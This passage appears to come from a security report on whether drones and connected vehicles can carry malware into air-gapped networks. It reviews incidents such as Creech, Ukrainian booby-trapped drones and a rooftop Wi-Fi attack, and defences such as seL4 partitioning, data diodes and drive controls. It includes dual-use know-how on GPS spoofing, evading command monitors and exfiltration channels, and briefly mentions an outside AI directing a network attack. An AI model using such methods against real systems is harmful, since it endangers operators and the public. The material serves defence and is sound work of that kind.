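In *Computer Virus Hits U.S. Drone Fleet*, a report for Wired, Shachtman (2011) cites three unnamed sources who described a virus in the drones' "cockpits" that recorded every key the pilots pressed. It had infected classified and unclassified machines, and it kept returning after technicians wiped it. The sources thought it was probably harmless but were not sure.

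A week later, Air Force Space Command's *Malware Did Not Affect U.S. Air Force Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operations* (2011) gave a reassuring account. It described a common program for stealing passwords, not one that records keystrokes, on a stand-alone network that supported the missions. The flight controls were on a separate system, and the pilots never lost control of an aircraft. Space Command added that the program was not designed to transmit data or video. That is hard to take literally, because a thief has to receive stolen passwords to use them, but a stand-alone network would have blocked the transmission anyway.

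In both accounts, removable drives are the most likely route. The military had restricted their use since Agent.BTZ, but Creech had an exemption. Crews there used portable hard drives to load new maps and move mission videos between computers, according to a longer copy of Shachtman's report on Transcend. Space Command confirmed that the malware was on such drives. General Robert Kehler, the head of US Strategic Command, said that it came "from the wild" and had probably entered when someone changed a hard drive, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Treating a Virus*. Investigators had not finished their work when he spoke, so the drives are strongly suspected, but no published finding confirms that they were the route.

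The accounts disagree about who knew of the infection and when. Space Command said that the 24th Air Force, which defends the service's networks, detected the malware on 15 September and told Creech. Shachtman (2011), in *Get Hacked, Don't Tell*, reported that Creech had known for two weeks and kept quiet, and that the 24th Air Force learned of the infection from his earlier article. Both accounts could be partly true if an automatic scanner raised an alert that nobody passed on to senior officers. Space Command had an interest in showing that its systems had worked. Shachtman's sources were unnamed, and at least one of them belonged to the network staff who felt left out.

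The Creech infection is the closest recorded case to an attack through a drone's own data, although no drone carried the malware and nobody has shown that an enemy sent it. The portable drives that probably infected the network were used to carry the aircraft's maps and videos. If an attacker had put code among a drone's recordings, the same drives could have carried it to the support network.

### Ukrainian drones that attack their captors' equipment

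In April 2025 several outlets reported that Ukraine had begun to put malware in its drones to harm Russian soldiers who captured and reused them. McNabb (2025), in *Ukraine's Trojan Horse Drones*, describes three kinds. The simplest burns out a USB port when someone connects the drone to a computer. Another locks the drone's chips so nobody can install new software. The most advanced stays hidden until the Russians fly the drone, then takes control of it or reveals its new pilot's location.

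All of this goes back to a video on social media and a Reddit post listing the malware's effects. Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* summarises an analysis of them by Vikram Mittal, a defence writer at Forbes. Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine using drones loaded with malware to disrupt Russian operations* adds that the video appears to come from Russian sources. The coverage includes no sample of the code, no independent examination of a drone and no Ukrainian confirmation. McNabb's division of the malware into basic, intermediate and advanced is therefore more precise than the evidence supports.

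Some of the claims are more plausible than others. A drone's designer can easily block new software, as some consumer products do. The drone could also reveal its new pilot's position if it still has a way to send messages to Ukraine. Malware alone is less likely to burn out a port, because software usually can't produce a damaging voltage unless someone has also changed the electronics.

Both sides could also benefit from the story whether or not it was true. A Russian technician might post a warning after a single damaged port, whatever the cause. Ukraine would gain from the rumour because Russian workshops would have to treat every captured drone as a trap and take longer to study it.

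None of the reports describes an attack on a network, isolated or otherwise. The supposed targets are the captured drone, its new pilot and any equipment connected to the drone by cable. Straight Arrow News cites analysts who think later versions could attack Russian battlefield networks.

The method still deserves attention because the victim does the hardest part by carrying the attacker's drone indoors to study it. Like the thumb drives on sale in Kabul, the drone is something the other side wants enough to bring inside. If a workshop connects captured drones to an isolated computer, code on the drones could cross the air gap. Aleks's experiments, in which a drone took over its own control station, suggest that the software on such a computer may not be protected against a hostile drone.

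### Two drones on a financial firm's roof

On 10 October 2022, security researcher Greg Linares described on Twitter the best-known case of a drone carrying a cyber attack. Dark Reading's *Airborne Drones Are Dropping Cyber-Spy Exploits in the Wild* (2022) reported it two days later.

According to Linares, a financial company noticed unusual activity on its internal network that summer. Its security staff traced the activity to a Wi-Fi signal and followed it to the roof, where they found two modified DJI drones. One carried a device for attacking Wi-Fi networks. The other, a much larger model, carried a small computer with its own mobile-phone connection. The intruders had targeted an internal web page that staff used for shared documents, hoping to find passwords and reach other devices. Linares called the attack "a limited success". One drone still worked but was damaged, apparently because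 the attackers crashed it while trying to get it back.

The incident probably happened much as Linares described it. The account is specific and comes from a named expert, and the attack required no technology that was new in 2022. Russian officers had already parked a car full of Wi-Fi hacking equipment beside an international organisation's headquarters in 2018, and a drone can take such equipment where a car can't go. But the account is one person's testimony. Linares did not name the company, and neither it nor the police has publicly confirmed the story. Dark Reading's statement that such attacks were no longer hypothetical depended entirely on his thread.

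Even if the account is accurate, the drones attacked the company's ordinary office Wi-Fi, not an isolated network. Wi-Fi broadcasts to anyone within range, so a visitor in the lobby could have made the same attack. The same equipment could have worked against a closed network with a weak Wi-Fi link, but not against an air-gapped one.

Short battery life was a serious limit in the experiments with hovering drones, but a drone parked on a roof doesn't have to power its motors. If a drone uses 300 watts to hover and empties its battery in half an hour, the same charge would run a ten-watt computer and radio for 15 hours, although the drone would have to save some of it for the trip home. Even with that reserve, a parked drone might be able to relay an outside AI's commands for the five hours that the attack on AISI's simulated network lasted.

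Linares estimated that the attackers spent no more than $15,000 and said this was the third drone attack he had come across in two years. Dark Reading gives no details of the other two. If one researcher did come across three, there were probably others, but he may have been using a broad definition of a drone attack.

### Other drone incidents in 2025 and 2026

Many reports since then have described hacked drones, or drones that used explosives to attack computers, but none confirms that a drone carried code into an isolated network.

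China's Ministry of State Security warned in August 2026 that foreign intelligence agencies were attacking drones that pilots control over the mobile-phone network. Global Times' *China's MSS warns of foreign spy attacks targeting networked drones* describes a case in which intruders abroad got into the online platform that a large Chinese company used to manage its inspection drones, and looked at flight logs and inspection records. The ministry blamed unpatched flaws and weak passwords. It named neither the company nor the foreign agency, and it has reasons to publicise foreign spying. The intruders came in over the internet, and the drones were their target rather than a means of attack.

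Handala, a hacking group linked to Iran, claimed in June 2026 that it had watched the FBI's drone footage for months. AFP's *Iran-linked group claims hack of FBI drones* reports that SITE, an organisation that monitors extremist groups, disputed this, and that at least one of the videos came from a different source. The claimed hack would again have targeted drones rather than used them to carry out an attack.

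Iranian drones carrying explosives damaged two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain in March 2026, according to IT Brew's *Drones are introducing "three-dimensional" security risks* (2026). An attacker who wants to stop a computer from working may find a bomb simpler than malware, since a bomb requires no knowledge of the network. A drone with a cyber payload makes sense mainly for an attacker who wants to steal data, leave no sign of the attack or cause damage much later.

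### Comparing the routes

| Case | What carried the code | Was the network isolated? | What the public evidence shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent.BTZ, 2008 | USB drive | Yes, a classified network | Code ran inside and spread widely |
| Stuxnet, found in 2010 | USB drive | Yes, at a uranium plant | Destroyed centrifuges |
| Creech, 2011 | Portable hard drives, probably | Yes, a stand-alone support network | Common malware ran, with no known harm |
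| GoldenJackal, 2019–2024 | USB drives | Yes, at the embassy | ESET recovered most of the tools, but not the one that took files out |
| APT37, 2025 | Removable media | Unknown | Park analysed tools built for air gaps |
| Financial firm's roof, 2022 | Two drones | No, ordinary office Wi-Fi | Limited access, on one researcher's word |
| Ukrainian drones, 2025 | Captured drones | No network mentioned | No effect shown |

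In every successful attack that used a drive, an employee with permission to be there carried it past the guards, found the right computer and plugged it in, often repeatedly. The attacker had less speed and control as a result, because each exchange of messages had to wait for the employee's next trip. A drone outside the building has no such helper, so it can work only if the network has a radio, as the financial firm's did, or if malware from an earlier breach is already sending signals.

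USB drives are also cheaper and safer for the attacker than drones, so there is little reason to use drones while USB drives still work. A spy in another country can infect a connected computer by email and wait for staff to carry the malware to the isolated network on a USB drive, as ESET found in several cases. Someone has to launch a drone within flying range, and if it crashes, the victim gets the equipment, as apparently happened on the roof.

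If more organisations block their USB ports or inspect every drive, spies will look for other ways in, and past cases will be a poorer guide to future ones. Spies might bribe or recruit an employee before trying a drone. In November 2026 the head of the Indian Air Force, Air Chief Marshal Ashutosh Dixit, said that because his service's networks were air-gapped, the threat now came from insiders, according to Hindustan Times. He gave no example, but his view is consistent with the minority of ESET's cases in which someone on site seems to have helped.

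Of the possible drone routes, past cases give the most support to someone bringing an aircraft or its memory card indoors and connecting it to a computer. The aircraft or card is then a form of removable media, and Creech and Kabul both show how easily such media get past the rules. The route that appears in most headlines, a drone sending an attack through the air, is supported only by the rooftop case, in which the network was open to the internet.

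### What the lack of confirmed cases is worth

No public case confirms that a drone has breached an isolated network. This is reassuring only to the extent that such a breach would be likely to become public.

Suppose there have been ten such breaches and each had a 5% chance of becoming public. The chance that all ten stayed secret is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Someone who initially thought ten breaches and no breaches were equally likely should, after hearing of none, raise the probability of no breaches only to about 63%. The absence of reports would be much stronger evidence against a hundred breaches, which would have only a 0.6% chance of all staying secret. If each breach had a 1% chance of becoming public instead of 5%, even a hundred would have a 37% chance of all staying secret.

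Nobody knows how likely a breach of an isolated network is to become public, but there are reasons to think the chance is low. Air-gapped computers do not send security companies the automatic reports that reveal most new malware. Organisations that isolate their networks also have the strongest reasons to keep a breach quiet. If Shachtman's sources were right, Creech kept its breach secret even from the Air Force's own network defenders.

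Connected networks have the same problem to a lesser degree. Reuters' *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* reported in November 2026 that intruders had breached a system that handles logistics, personnel and munitions data. The Air Force declined to discuss it, so Reuters relied on unnamed sources, who said that staff had discovered the breach only within the previous month or so. Associated Press' *Hackers got into the Air Force cloud computing system* (2026) dates the intrusion to early 2026. If both are right, the intruders went unnoticed for most of a year on a network with far better monitoring than an isolated one usually has. Unnamed sources disagreed about how serious the breach was, as others had over Creech. One told Reuters it was "a big deal", while another told AP it was a minor nuisance.

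A drone breach might also be recorded as another kind of attack. The financial firm knew drones were involved because its staff found them on the roof. If the attackers had flown them away an hour earlier, the staff would have found signs of a Wi-Fi intruder but no drones, and might have blamed someone in the street. Similarly, investigators can find malware on an air-gapped computer, but a drone that filmed the computer's blinking light through a window leaves no evidence.

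Few organisations could check afterwards whether a drone had been overhead. Jaz Banga, who runs a company that sells protection against drones, told a security conference in March 2026 that New York City has more than 14,000 anonymous drone flights a month, or about 460 a day. Banga has a commercial interest in the figure, and nearly all of those flights are presumably harmless, but a guard who sees a drone has no easy way to tell what it is carrying.

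The same secrecy and lack of automatic reports apply to USB attacks, yet investigators have found around 20 toolsets for them. If spies had used drones against isolated networks as often as USB drives, somebody would probably have recovered a crashed aircraft carrying a suspicious computer and talked about it, as Linares did. The lack of reported cases is therefore reasonable evidence that the method is rare, but much weaker evidence that nobody has used it. It gives almost no reassurance to an organisation valuable enough to be among the first targets.

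The delays in the USB cases also suggest that it is too early to judge. GoldenJackal's attack on the embassy became public about five years after it began. SecurityWeek reports that a tool called USBStealer dates from 2005 but remained unknown to the public until 2014. If a drone breached an isolated network in 2025 and the breach also stayed hidden for nine years, the public would learn of it in 2034.

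## Defences built into vehicles and their supply chains

To take over a vehicle, or use the victim's own drone to carry an attack, an attacker has to get past the protections built into it. An outsider usually reaches the radio link first and the internal network last. Hardly any of these protections have faced a demanding public test. The main exception is a helicopter whose camera software the American military handed over to hackers.

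### The command link and satellite navigation

Authentication and encryption together stop strangers from commanding a vehicle or reading its messages, but not from jamming the link. The damage from a captured drone depends on how its owner distributed the keys. If 100 drones share one key, an enemy who extracts it from a crashed drone can command the other 99 until the owner changes the key on all of them. Giving each drone its own key limits the exposure to the drone that crashed.

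Authentication also fails if the attacker controls the control station, because the station then signs the attacker's commands with the genuine key. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (Amorim, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) discusses harmful commands that are correctly formed and authenticated. An attacker might order a drone to open its parachute while it is still climbing. ArduPilot's documentation lists the conditions for opening the parachute safely, but earlier researchers found that the autopilot did not enforce them.

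Spoofed satellite signals bypass the command link. The usual defence is to compare the satellite position with other sources, especially inertial sensors, but these drift. If an accelerometer reads 0.01 metres per second squared too high, the position error grows with the square of the time, reaching 18 metres after one minute and 1,800 metres after ten. A spoofer who shifts the position slowly enough can stay within the error the drone has to allow for. Many navigation systems also use satellite positions to correct the inertial sensors, so a slow attack can corrupt the inertial estimate that the drone uses to check for spoofing.

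A camera that matches the ground to a stored map does not drift in this way, but it is of little use over open water or in fog. Europe's Galileo satellites now add a digital signature to their civilian navigation data, which stops an attacker from forging the data. An attacker can still change the position a receiver calculates by recording genuine signals and rebroadcasting them with a delay.

### Signed software and updates

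A manufacturer signs each update with a private key that it keeps secret. The vehicle checks the signature with a matching public key, which can verify signatures but can't create them. This is safer than MAVLink's shared key, because an enemy who takes a vehicle apart finds nothing that would let them sign an update. A well-designed vehicle also checks its software each time it starts. It refuses old versions, because an attacker could otherwise reinstall one that has a known flaw but still carries a valid signature.

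A digital signature proves who approved a piece of software, but not that it is safe. In an attack discovered in 2020, intruders at the American company SolarWinds added malicious code to a network-management program before the company signed it. Up to 18,000 customers downloaded the signed updates.

A carmaker that updated a few vehicles first would limit the damage from malicious code that acted immediately, but code that waited a month would reach the remaining vehicles too. A large owner, such as an army, could require its own signature as well as the manufacturer's. That lets its engineers inspect each update but slows urgent software fixes. Neither measure helps against a tampered spare part that arrives with its own chips and software.

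### Separating the flight software

The next defence is to confine attackers to the part of the vehicle they break into, on the assumption that one will eventually get in. The Jeep Cherokee's designers had done little to stop someone who controlled its radio from reaching the rest of the vehicle. DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) aimed to build a much stronger barrier and then have professionals attack it.

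DARPA's *HACMS* describes how researchers started with a hobby quadcopter. They rewrote about 80,000 of its 100,000 lines of code and divided the software on its main computer into partitions. They then moved to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly itself. Boeing's engineers believed it was immune to cyber attack. In 2013 a red team broke into it and, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by developers of the defence, could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere.

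The helicopter had two main computers. One flew the aircraft, while the other, the mission computer, communicated with the control station and ran the camera. The mission computer's software was a single large program on the Linux operating system, so a flaw in the camera code could expose everything else. Boeing's engineers rebuilt it in stages:

1. They moved the whole program into a virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside the real one. This added no security by itself but made the next stage possible.
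2. They split the program between several virtual machines, with only a few narrow channels for messages between them.
3. They rewrote the most important parts, including the encryption and the software that manages the mission, in a language that rules out common memory errors. They left the camera software in its own Linux virtual machine and assumed that attackers would take it over.

The barriers depend on seL4, a microkernel. A kernel is the program that controls what all the other programs on a computer can do, and a microkernel is a very small one. The developers of seL4 proved mathematically that its roughly 10,000 lines of code do what their specification describes, and a computer checked each step of the proof.

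Two further theorems matter most for a helicopter. The first, authority confinement, establishes that no component can gain more access than the designers' plan gives it. The second, integrity, establishes that a component can change only the data the plan allows it to change. If the plan gives the camera software no access to the flight commands, that software can't alter them, even if an attacker rewrites it.

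The researchers proved these things about the kernel alone because proof takes so much work. In *seL4* (2026), Gernot Heiser, a computer scientist in the Australian group that maintains the kernel, puts the first proof at 11 person-years, with 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of code. The effort grows with the square of the specification's size, *n*. A kernel such as Linux has about 1,000 times as much code, so if its specification were 1,000 times as long, the same method would take a million times the effort, or 11 million person-years. Dividing software into *k* equal modules and proving each separately could in theory cut the work to 1/*k*, since *k* × (*n*/*k*)² = *n*²/*k*, though Heiser calls that highly optimistic.

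### What happened when hackers attacked the helicopter

The red team had six weeks to attack the rebuilt Little Bird and failed. DARPA then gave it access to the camera partition. The attackers had full administrator rights there, as well as all the code and documentation, but still could not break out of the partition.

In February 2017 the helicopter flew itself around hills near Mesa, Arizona, with a safety pilot on board who did not touch the controls. During the flight, the hostile camera software attacked the mission computer, as did a virus from a USB stick plugged in during maintenance. The attacks compromised some subsystems, but the aircraft flew safely. DARPA's account mentions two test pilots, who noticed no difference in how the helicopter handled. Hackers at the DEF CON security conference later tried and failed to break into the protected quadcopter.

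Officials whose weapons had failed tests in the period the GAO reviewed complained that the red teams received too much help. In this test the defence held even though the red team had help, which makes the result more convincing. But six weeks is a short time, and a failed attack proves less than a successful one. The proof is the strongest reason to trust the barrier, and the red team mainly tested assumptions that the proof did not cover.

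The designers assumed strong encryption and excluded jamming from the exercise. They had no proof covering the whole system, and argued only informally from the kernel's theorems to the helicopter's safety. Heiser adds that the proofs don't hold if the processor is faulty or someone physically tampers with it, and that they don't rule out information leaks through timing. The proofs also apply only when the kernel runs on a single processor core, although most modern computers have several.

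Even with such a proof, an attacker who controls the camera can send the helicopter's mission software false pictures. The software validates what it receives, but a patterned umbrella like the one in FlyTrap produces valid pictures. DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025) therefore goes too far in suggesting that the proof implies "someone cannot hack it". Mills, Kapadia and Price (2025) likewise caution in *CORRECT BY CONSTRUCTION FOR LSCOA*, an article for the US Army, that these methods are no cure-all and that large neural networks give attackers new opportunities.

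### What has followed HACMS

The Chinese carmaker NIO has used seL4 in production cars since 2024, starting with the ONVO L60, and Heiser reports that national security systems use it too. DARPA has applied the HACMS tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks, and in 2024 the Army tested related methods on the MRZR, a light off-road vehicle. Mills and colleagues report that hackers who got into the MRZR could not make it do anything its operator had not approved, but they call the successes so far "disparate, small-scale and largely unharnessed".

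The most important military trial is still under way. In June 2025 the Air Force chose the MQ-9 Reaper as the first weapon in a new DARPA programme to move these tools into regular use. DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025) gives each project about 24 months, so results should arrive around the middle of 2027. The Air Force picked the Reaper partly because it expected fewer technical and cultural obstacles there, so a success might not carry over to an aircraft with more of them. Smaller 18-month projects, outlined in DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Capstone*, would have a red team attack a system before and after the changes. If DARPA publishes the results, outsiders will be able to see how the method performs beyond a few demonstration systems.

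Work by the aerospace company Collins shows how slow the move can be. Cofer (2025), in *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System*, reports that the company's drone software flew a simulated surveillance mission on seL4 without any changes to its code. Two of the applications would not fit on one processor core, so they ran on other computers in the laboratory. The rest ran together in a single virtual machine, an arrangement that resembles the first stage of the Little Bird's reconstruction. The virtual machine isolates these applications from anything else on the computer, but an intruder inside it could still move between them. Collins plans to add firewalls and a behaviour monitor.

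Cost and a shortage of skills are the main reasons for the slow pace. DARPA concedes that its tools are less polished than ordinary ones, take more effort at first and sometimes require a lot of expertise. Heiser notes that most successful uses of seL4 have involved its creators or several graduates of their university. The abstracts of the seL4 Summit (2026), a conference for the kernel's users, describe a deadlock over certification, in which regulators won't require proofs while the technology is immature and companies won't invest in it until regulators create a market. Martin Dehnel-Wild of the software company Kry10 argued at the summit that AI is rapidly making the methods easier to use. The programme also covered projects to put seL4 on a throwable reconnaissance robot and on Army ground vehicles.

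DARPA's work on parsers, the programs that decode incoming data, could also help control stations. The agency says that about 80% of the flaws in a leading public catalogue relate to parsing, and one of its programmes built tools to produce verified parsers. Aleks found the same kind of mistake in six programs that read messages from drones, and a verified parser might have prevented some of the resulting flaws. But DARPA's programme concentrated on document formats, so somebody would have to repeat the work for MAVLink.

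### Watching commands and internal networks

Separating the camera software from the flight controls doesn't stop harmful commands that arrive through the proper channel. Amorim and colleagues combine separation with a monitor called DATUM, which checks each command against rules before it reaches the autopilot. A rule might block parachute deployment while the drone is climbing. Without separation, an attacker who took over the drone's network software could bypass the monitor.

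The design ran with both ArduPilot and PX4, but only in simulation. Someone also has to write a rule for each danger, and MAVLink has more than 300 commands. An order to fly to an ordinary location would break no rule, even if the coordinates were an enemy airfield's.

Another kind of monitor watches the traffic between a vehicle's own computers. Weapons designers were slow to see the need for this. Tegler's *Securing the cockpit* reports that in 2015 Colonel Gregory Breazile of the US Marine Corps admitted that weapons contained "a lot of little closed networks" that nobody had thought of as networks. Many of these networks, like a car's CAN bus, carry messages without proof of who sent them. Adding a monitor to an old aircraft is easier than replacing every computer in it.

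The monitor learns what normal traffic looks like. If the brake computer sends a message every hundredth of a second and extra ones appear in between, something is probably imitating it. A computer that sends its usual messages at the usual times, but with slightly false values, is much harder to catch. To detect this, the monitor has to compare sources, such as the vehicle's speed as measured at the wheels and by satellite navigation.

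False alarms limit the usefulness of monitoring a vehicle's network. At 1,000 messages a second, the network carries 3.6 million an hour. A monitor that wrongly flags one message in a million would raise three or four false alarms an hour in each vehicle, or about 3,600 across a fleet of 1,000. People would soon ignore them, as the operators in GAO's review ignored a warning light that was always red. Requiring several warning signs before raising an alarm reduces false alarms but gives an attacker more time. Letting the monitor block messages by itself is faster but riskier, because an attacker could cause it to block genuine brake commands.

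### Choosing a safe response

Designers must decide in advance what a vehicle will do when it loses its link or suspects an intruder. Landing at once is sensible over a field but dangerous over a motorway. Returning home relies on navigation that an attacker may be spoofing. Driverless taxis that stop where they are can block a street, as Waymo's did during the San Francisco power cut.

A vehicle can keep a small, simple backup controller in a separate partition. If the main software misbehaves, the backup takes over and does something basic, such as holding the aircraft level and landing it with inertial sensors and a camera. The backup has far less code to check and accepts few outside inputs. It can't finish the mission, so an enemy who only wants to stop it still succeeds.

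For weapons, the most important part of the response is whether the machine may keep attacking. Semi-autonomous weapons attack only targets that a person has selected. For those on uncrewed vehicles, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, as revised in January 2023, requires a design that prevents the weapon from choosing and attacking new targets by itself if communications fail. An intruder who can imitate the operator could still select a target.

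### UN Regulation 155

The main international rules on car cybersecurity are in UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), which many countries apply through their own laws. A government authority first certifies the manufacturer's system for managing cyber risks, from design until the cars are off the road. It then examines each type of vehicle before approving it for sale. The certificate for this system lasts at most three years, and the manufacturer must report to the authority at least once a year on attacks and on whether its protections still work. A companion, Regulation 156, covers software updates.

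According to *UN R155 compliance*, a guide from the car-security company VicOne, the regulation has applied to all new vehicles in the European Union since July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 2026. The United States does not use this approval system, so the regulation did not bind Subaru's American operation when Curry got into its staff website.

*Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from the Vehicle Certification Agency, Britain's approval authority, explains that both regulations work by audit, including interviews with the manufacturer's staff, which is very different from conventional vehicle rules. Inspectors can measure the result of a crash test, but no standard test can establish that a car is safe from hackers, because their methods change. An audit can find out whether anyone at the company is looking for flaws and able to repair them, but it provides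 much weaker evidence about any particular car than Ruter's examination in the mine did.

Governments are due to vote in March 2027 on an amendment clarifying which vehicles and systems the regulation covers, according to a working party's 2026 report on the regulatory website GlobalAutoRegs. A separate proposal, GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155 and R156* (2026), would require an authority to refuse to approve a vehicle if a different authority had certified the manufacturer's security system. That would presumably stop companies from choosing the most lenient auditor.

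### Security requirements for American weapons

The Pentagon relies more on testing. *Operational Resilience in Cyberspace*, from the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, summarises two instructions, 5000.89 and 8500.01, which require cyber testing during the development of every system. This includes prototypes meant for eventual use, and older weapons whenever their software, hardware or mission changes. Programmes on the fast purchasing routes must also undergo these tests, even if they use those routes to avoid the later operational tests.

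Testers must find out whether a weapon can prevent an attack from disrupting its mission, detect and diagnose what has happened, report it, and recover. This requirement does not oblige the weapon to pass, and DOT&E rated four of 12 systems as not survivable in 2025.

Equipment that armed forces already own is harder to protect. Congress ordered a review of major weapons in a law for the 2016 financial year, and the Air Force set up an office for it. Tegler reports that the Air Force identified 50 weapon systems at risk and ranked them in four priority levels, with the B-2 and B-52H bombers and several satellite systems at the top. The findings of the wider review were to be classified, so the public can't tell how many flaws the armed forces have since repaired.

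### Bans by country of origin

The United States also restricts vehicles according to who makes them. A Commerce Department rule issued in January 2025 covers connected cars, which exchange data with the outside by radio. Starting with model year 2027, it bans the import and sale of cars that rely on software from suppliers under Chinese or Russian ownership, control or jurisdiction to run their outside connections or to drive themselves. A ban on the connection hardware follows in model year 2030. The rule excludes vehicles over 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes), so it would not cover a city bus like the Yutong that Ruter examined.

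A law passed in December 2023 stops federal agencies from buying drones made by Chinese companies, with some exceptions. In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission, which approves radio equipment for sale, added new drones and critical drone parts made in any foreign country to its list of equipment that poses an unacceptable risk. New models on the list can't get approval, but people may keep using drones they already own, and shops may sell models approved earlier. The commission soon made temporary exceptions, including for drones that the Pentagon had already vetted.

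Critics object that such bans leave ordinary flaws untouched, and the evidence supports this objection. The Jeep and Subaru flaws were in Western and Japanese cars, and those in PX4 and the control-station programs were in open-source code that anyone can inspect. An American drone that accepts unsigned commands is as easy to take over as a Chinese one. A ban could even make things worse by pushing buyers towards a few domestic suppliers, so that more vehicles shared the same flaw.

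Supporters reply that the manufacturer's update channel is itself a way in, and that fixing flaws won't close it. Signing, the main protection for updates, keeps out everyone except the signer. If a government can order a company to send a malicious update, it will carry a valid signature. Buying from a company beyond that government's reach removes this particular danger.

Each argument is right about the threat it addresses, so the case for a ban depends on how likely a government is to give such an order and how much damage would follow. A ban seems easier to justify for an army's drones or a city's evacuation buses than for a farmer's crop-spraying drone, which few governments would try to sabotage. Owners can also control the channel without banning the vehicle, for instance by filtering and delaying updates, as Ruter preferred, or by requiring a second signature, though both methods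 need skilled staff.

Owners of vehicles already in use who distrust a software supplier must either keep accepting its updates, which lets it continue to change the vehicle's software, or refuse them and leave known flaws unfixed. The Commerce Department's rule partly deals with this by allowing software written before 17 March 2026, provided that no Chinese or Russian company maintains or alters it afterwards. Someone else then has to maintain it, which may be very difficult for a carmaker that bought the software without its source code.

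## Defences of the isolated network and its surroundings

The owner of an isolated network can control what connects to it and, to some extent, what comes within range of it. The owner can't choose how manufacturers build cars and drones. Visitors will park near the building, strangers may fly drones over it, and the organisation's own drones will return with photographs that somebody inside needs.

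### Removable media

In the known breaches of air-gapped networks, people carried the malware in on removable media, so most owners should start by controlling its use. NIST advises them to buy and manage their own drives and treat all others as untrusted, which would have ruled out a thumb drive from a shop in Kabul. Only authorised staff should use the drives, and only for approved purposes. A label can show which network each drive belongs to.

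Some people will still break the rules. If staff carry files across the gap 500 times a year and use an approved drive 99% of the time, five unapproved drives still reach the network. NIST therefore also recommends disabling unneeded ports, either in software or physically with a lock or epoxy glue. Glue is cheap and stops both careless and dishonest employees from using a port, but attackers can still get in through any port left open.

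A scanning station is a computer, kept off the isolated network, that checks each drive for malware. NIST recommends scanning drives both before and after use. The station catches malware that its software recognises but may miss the rest. This is a serious gap, since five of the six tools in the APT37 campaign were new. Every drive also passes through the station, so malware that took over the station could infect them all. The owner can reduce this risk by regularly restoring the station from a clean copy.

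The station is more useful if it also copies only the files that staff need onto a clean drive. Someone who asked for 40 photographs would receive only those, without the malicious shortcuts or self-opening files that most of the tools in ESET's study relied on. A photograph could still exploit a flaw in the program that opens it, but the attacker would need to know of such a flaw.

Two simple controls on NIST's list would have disrupted GoldenJackal's attack on the embassy in Belarus, which relied on a USB drive to carry details of the isolated computer back out. A physical write-protect switch lets staff bring files in on a drive but stops malware from saving anything to it. Reformatting the drive before using it on different equipment would normally erase the malware and anything it had collected. The isolated computer might still have been infected initially, but the attackers would not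 have received the details they used to choose their next programs.

NIST also lists encryption and checksums. Encryption protects the files if someone loses the drive. A checksum is a short number calculated from a file's contents. The recipient recalculates it to see whether the file changed on the way. Neither helps if the file was malicious from the start.

### What a data diode blocks

In a common type of data diode, an optical fibre connects a light source on the sending side to a light sensor on the receiving side. The receiving side has no light source, so an intruder can't reverse the flow by exploiting a software flaw or stealing a password. A firewall offers less certainty because it filters traffic in software, and an intruder who controls it can change its rules.

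The drawback is that the sender cannot confirm that the data arrived. Ordinary file transfers rely on confirmation from the receiver, so the computers on either side of a diode need special software, and the sender often has to send the data more than once. Suppose 1% of data blocks are lost in transit and the sender transmits each block three times. If the losses are independent, all three copies are lost for only one block in a million, and a file of 10,000 blocks arrives intact about 99% of the time.

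The best direction for the diode depends on what the owner fears most. A diode that only lets data out keeps outside commands from reaching a power plant, but malware brought in on a USB stick could hide stolen files among the readings the plant sends out. At a million bits per second, a gigabyte would take a little over two hours to send, compared with about three months over the fastest radio channel in the RAMBO experiment. An attacker with access to the diode's output would also not need a drone near the building to pick up radio signals.

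An inward diode suits a network that imports maps and holds secret data. Malicious files can come in and do damage, but no stolen data can leave through the diode, and the attacker can't see how the attack is going. If the owner installs one diode in each direction, the network has a two-way connection again, and the owner must check everything that passes through either diode.

Inward diodes work well for drone photographs. Staff read the drone's memory card on a computer outside the isolated network, and that computer sends the pictures in through the diode. The card is never connected to the isolated network, so it can't carry data out on the drone's next flight. Mission plans are harder, because a secret route prepared on the isolated network has to leave it to reach the aircraft. The crew could put each plan on a new card and destroy the card after the flight, which costs little if there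 are only a few flights a day.

### Returning, repaired and captured vehicles

In Aleks's experiments, an infected drone took over its own control station, so owners have reason to distrust even their own aircraft. A cautious owner would treat a returning drone as possibly infected and take it to a separate bench with its own computer, which has no network connection. The bench's cables and drives would stay there, and technicians would regularly restore the computer from a clean copy.

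Next, the technicians wipe the drone and reinstall its software. They should do this with equipment separate from the drone where they can, because infected software might falsely report that it had erased itself. Even a thorough wipe may miss code in the radio, the camera or any other part with its own chip. Replacing the memory card is simpler than cleaning it, and a new card usually costs less than the technician's time.

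A vehicle back from repair needs the same treatment and a check of its parts against the owner's list, because the workshop may have fitted components the owner has never seen.

Captured drones are the most dangerous, because an enemy may have prepared them for capture. Technicians should open them in a room that blocks radio signals, in case they transmit their position, and connect them only to an expendable computer. They should also copy the memory before wiping anything, since wiping destroys evidence of who built any malware and how. They can send their report to the isolated network on paper.

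These precautions take time. If each drone spends 20 minutes on the bench, a unit that flies 30 missions a day needs ten hours of a technician's work each day. An electricity company that inspects one substation a week will hardly notice the delay, but soldiers under fire will probably skip the precautions. They could instead keep their control stations off any isolated network, so that an infection might spread among the drones and stations but not reach that network.

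### Wireless parts, lights and windows

Removing a computer's wireless card is safer than switching it off in software, because malware might switch it on again. The same applies to wireless printers and the small receivers that come with wireless mice. Removing this hardware enforces the rule that an air-gapped network has no wireless links. In a closed network, it removes unneeded radio links but leaves those the network depends on.

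Most of the optical channels in the experiments have remedies that cost little more than tape over a hard-drive light. The owner can turn computers away from the window, place the scanner where outside light can't reach it, and keep security cameras off the network that holds secret files.

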